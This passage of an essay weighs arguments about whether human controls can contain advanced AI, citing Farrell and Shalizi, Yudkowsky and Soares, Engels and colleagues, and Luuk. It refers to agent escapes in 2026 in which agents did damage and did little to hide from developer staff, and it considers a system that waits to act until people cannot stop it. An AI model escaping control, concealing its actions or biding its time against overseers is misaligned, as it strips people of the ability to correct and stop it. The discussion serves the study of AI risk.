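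Farrell and Shalizi reject the comparison for a different reason. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they call it a category error to see large models as self-motivated agents in the making. They regard AI as a social technology, like a market or a bureaucracy, which condenses information into a form people can use. A price condenses what thousands of buyers and sellers know, and a language model condenses an enormous body of text. On this view, the useful question is who gains power over whom when people adopt AI. Asking whether an AI will be loyal is a mistake, much as Jensen and Meckling thought it a mistake to ask about a firm's goals.

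This is a good reason not to assume that an AI has human wants. But an agent in the economic sense does not need desires of its own, and the July agents would have done the same damage with or without motives. Farrell and Shalizi themselves observe that markets and bureaucracies have destroyed older ways of life without intending to. If they are right about AI, overseers should not expect to deter the system itself and should instead sanction the people who build and use it.

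### No second attempt

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think no institution could contain a superintelligence. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that nobody can choose what a superintelligence will want, because developers grow AI systems through training rather than designing them piece by piece. They think it would probably want something that leaves no place for people. They also think it would win any conflict with people, just as a chess player can expect to lose to a much stronger opponent without being able to predict the moves.

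Aviation became safe because overseers survived failures and learned from them. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the first failure with an AI able to overpower people would be the last, so overseers could not learn from it. Developers can learn from mistakes with weaker systems, but the two argue that success with those systems is poor evidence about one that could overpower people.

Engels and colleagues offer a way to calculate what this would mean over time. Suppose a developer has to control a new system every three months, and each attempt carries a 1% risk of permanently losing control. The chance of still being in control falls to half after about 17 years. If the risk is 10% each time, that takes about 20 months. Nobody knows the true figure. Engels and colleagues note that LeCun considers the overall danger negligible, while Amodei put it at 10% to 20% in 2023.

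Luuk rejects the premise that a superintelligence could always find a way past its controls. It would have to find a flaw, get the information and access needed to exploit it, and act before anyone responded. Whether it could do all this depends on the particular system of controls. He concedes that if the premise were true, controls would ultimately be futile, and only the AI's own goals could protect people.

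Much therefore depends on whether AI systems have small failures before they can cause large ones. The escapes of 2026 are some evidence that they do, since people survived them and changed their procedures. But those agents were poor planners and did little to hide from their developer's staff. Small failures would give less warning about a system that could predict how people would respond and waited to act until they could not stop it.

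Yudkowsky and Soares still see a role for human institutions. They want an international treaty that stops anyone from building a superintelligence, with governments monitoring the most powerful computer chips. The treaty would have to restrain companies and states, which have something to lose and employ people who can inform on them.
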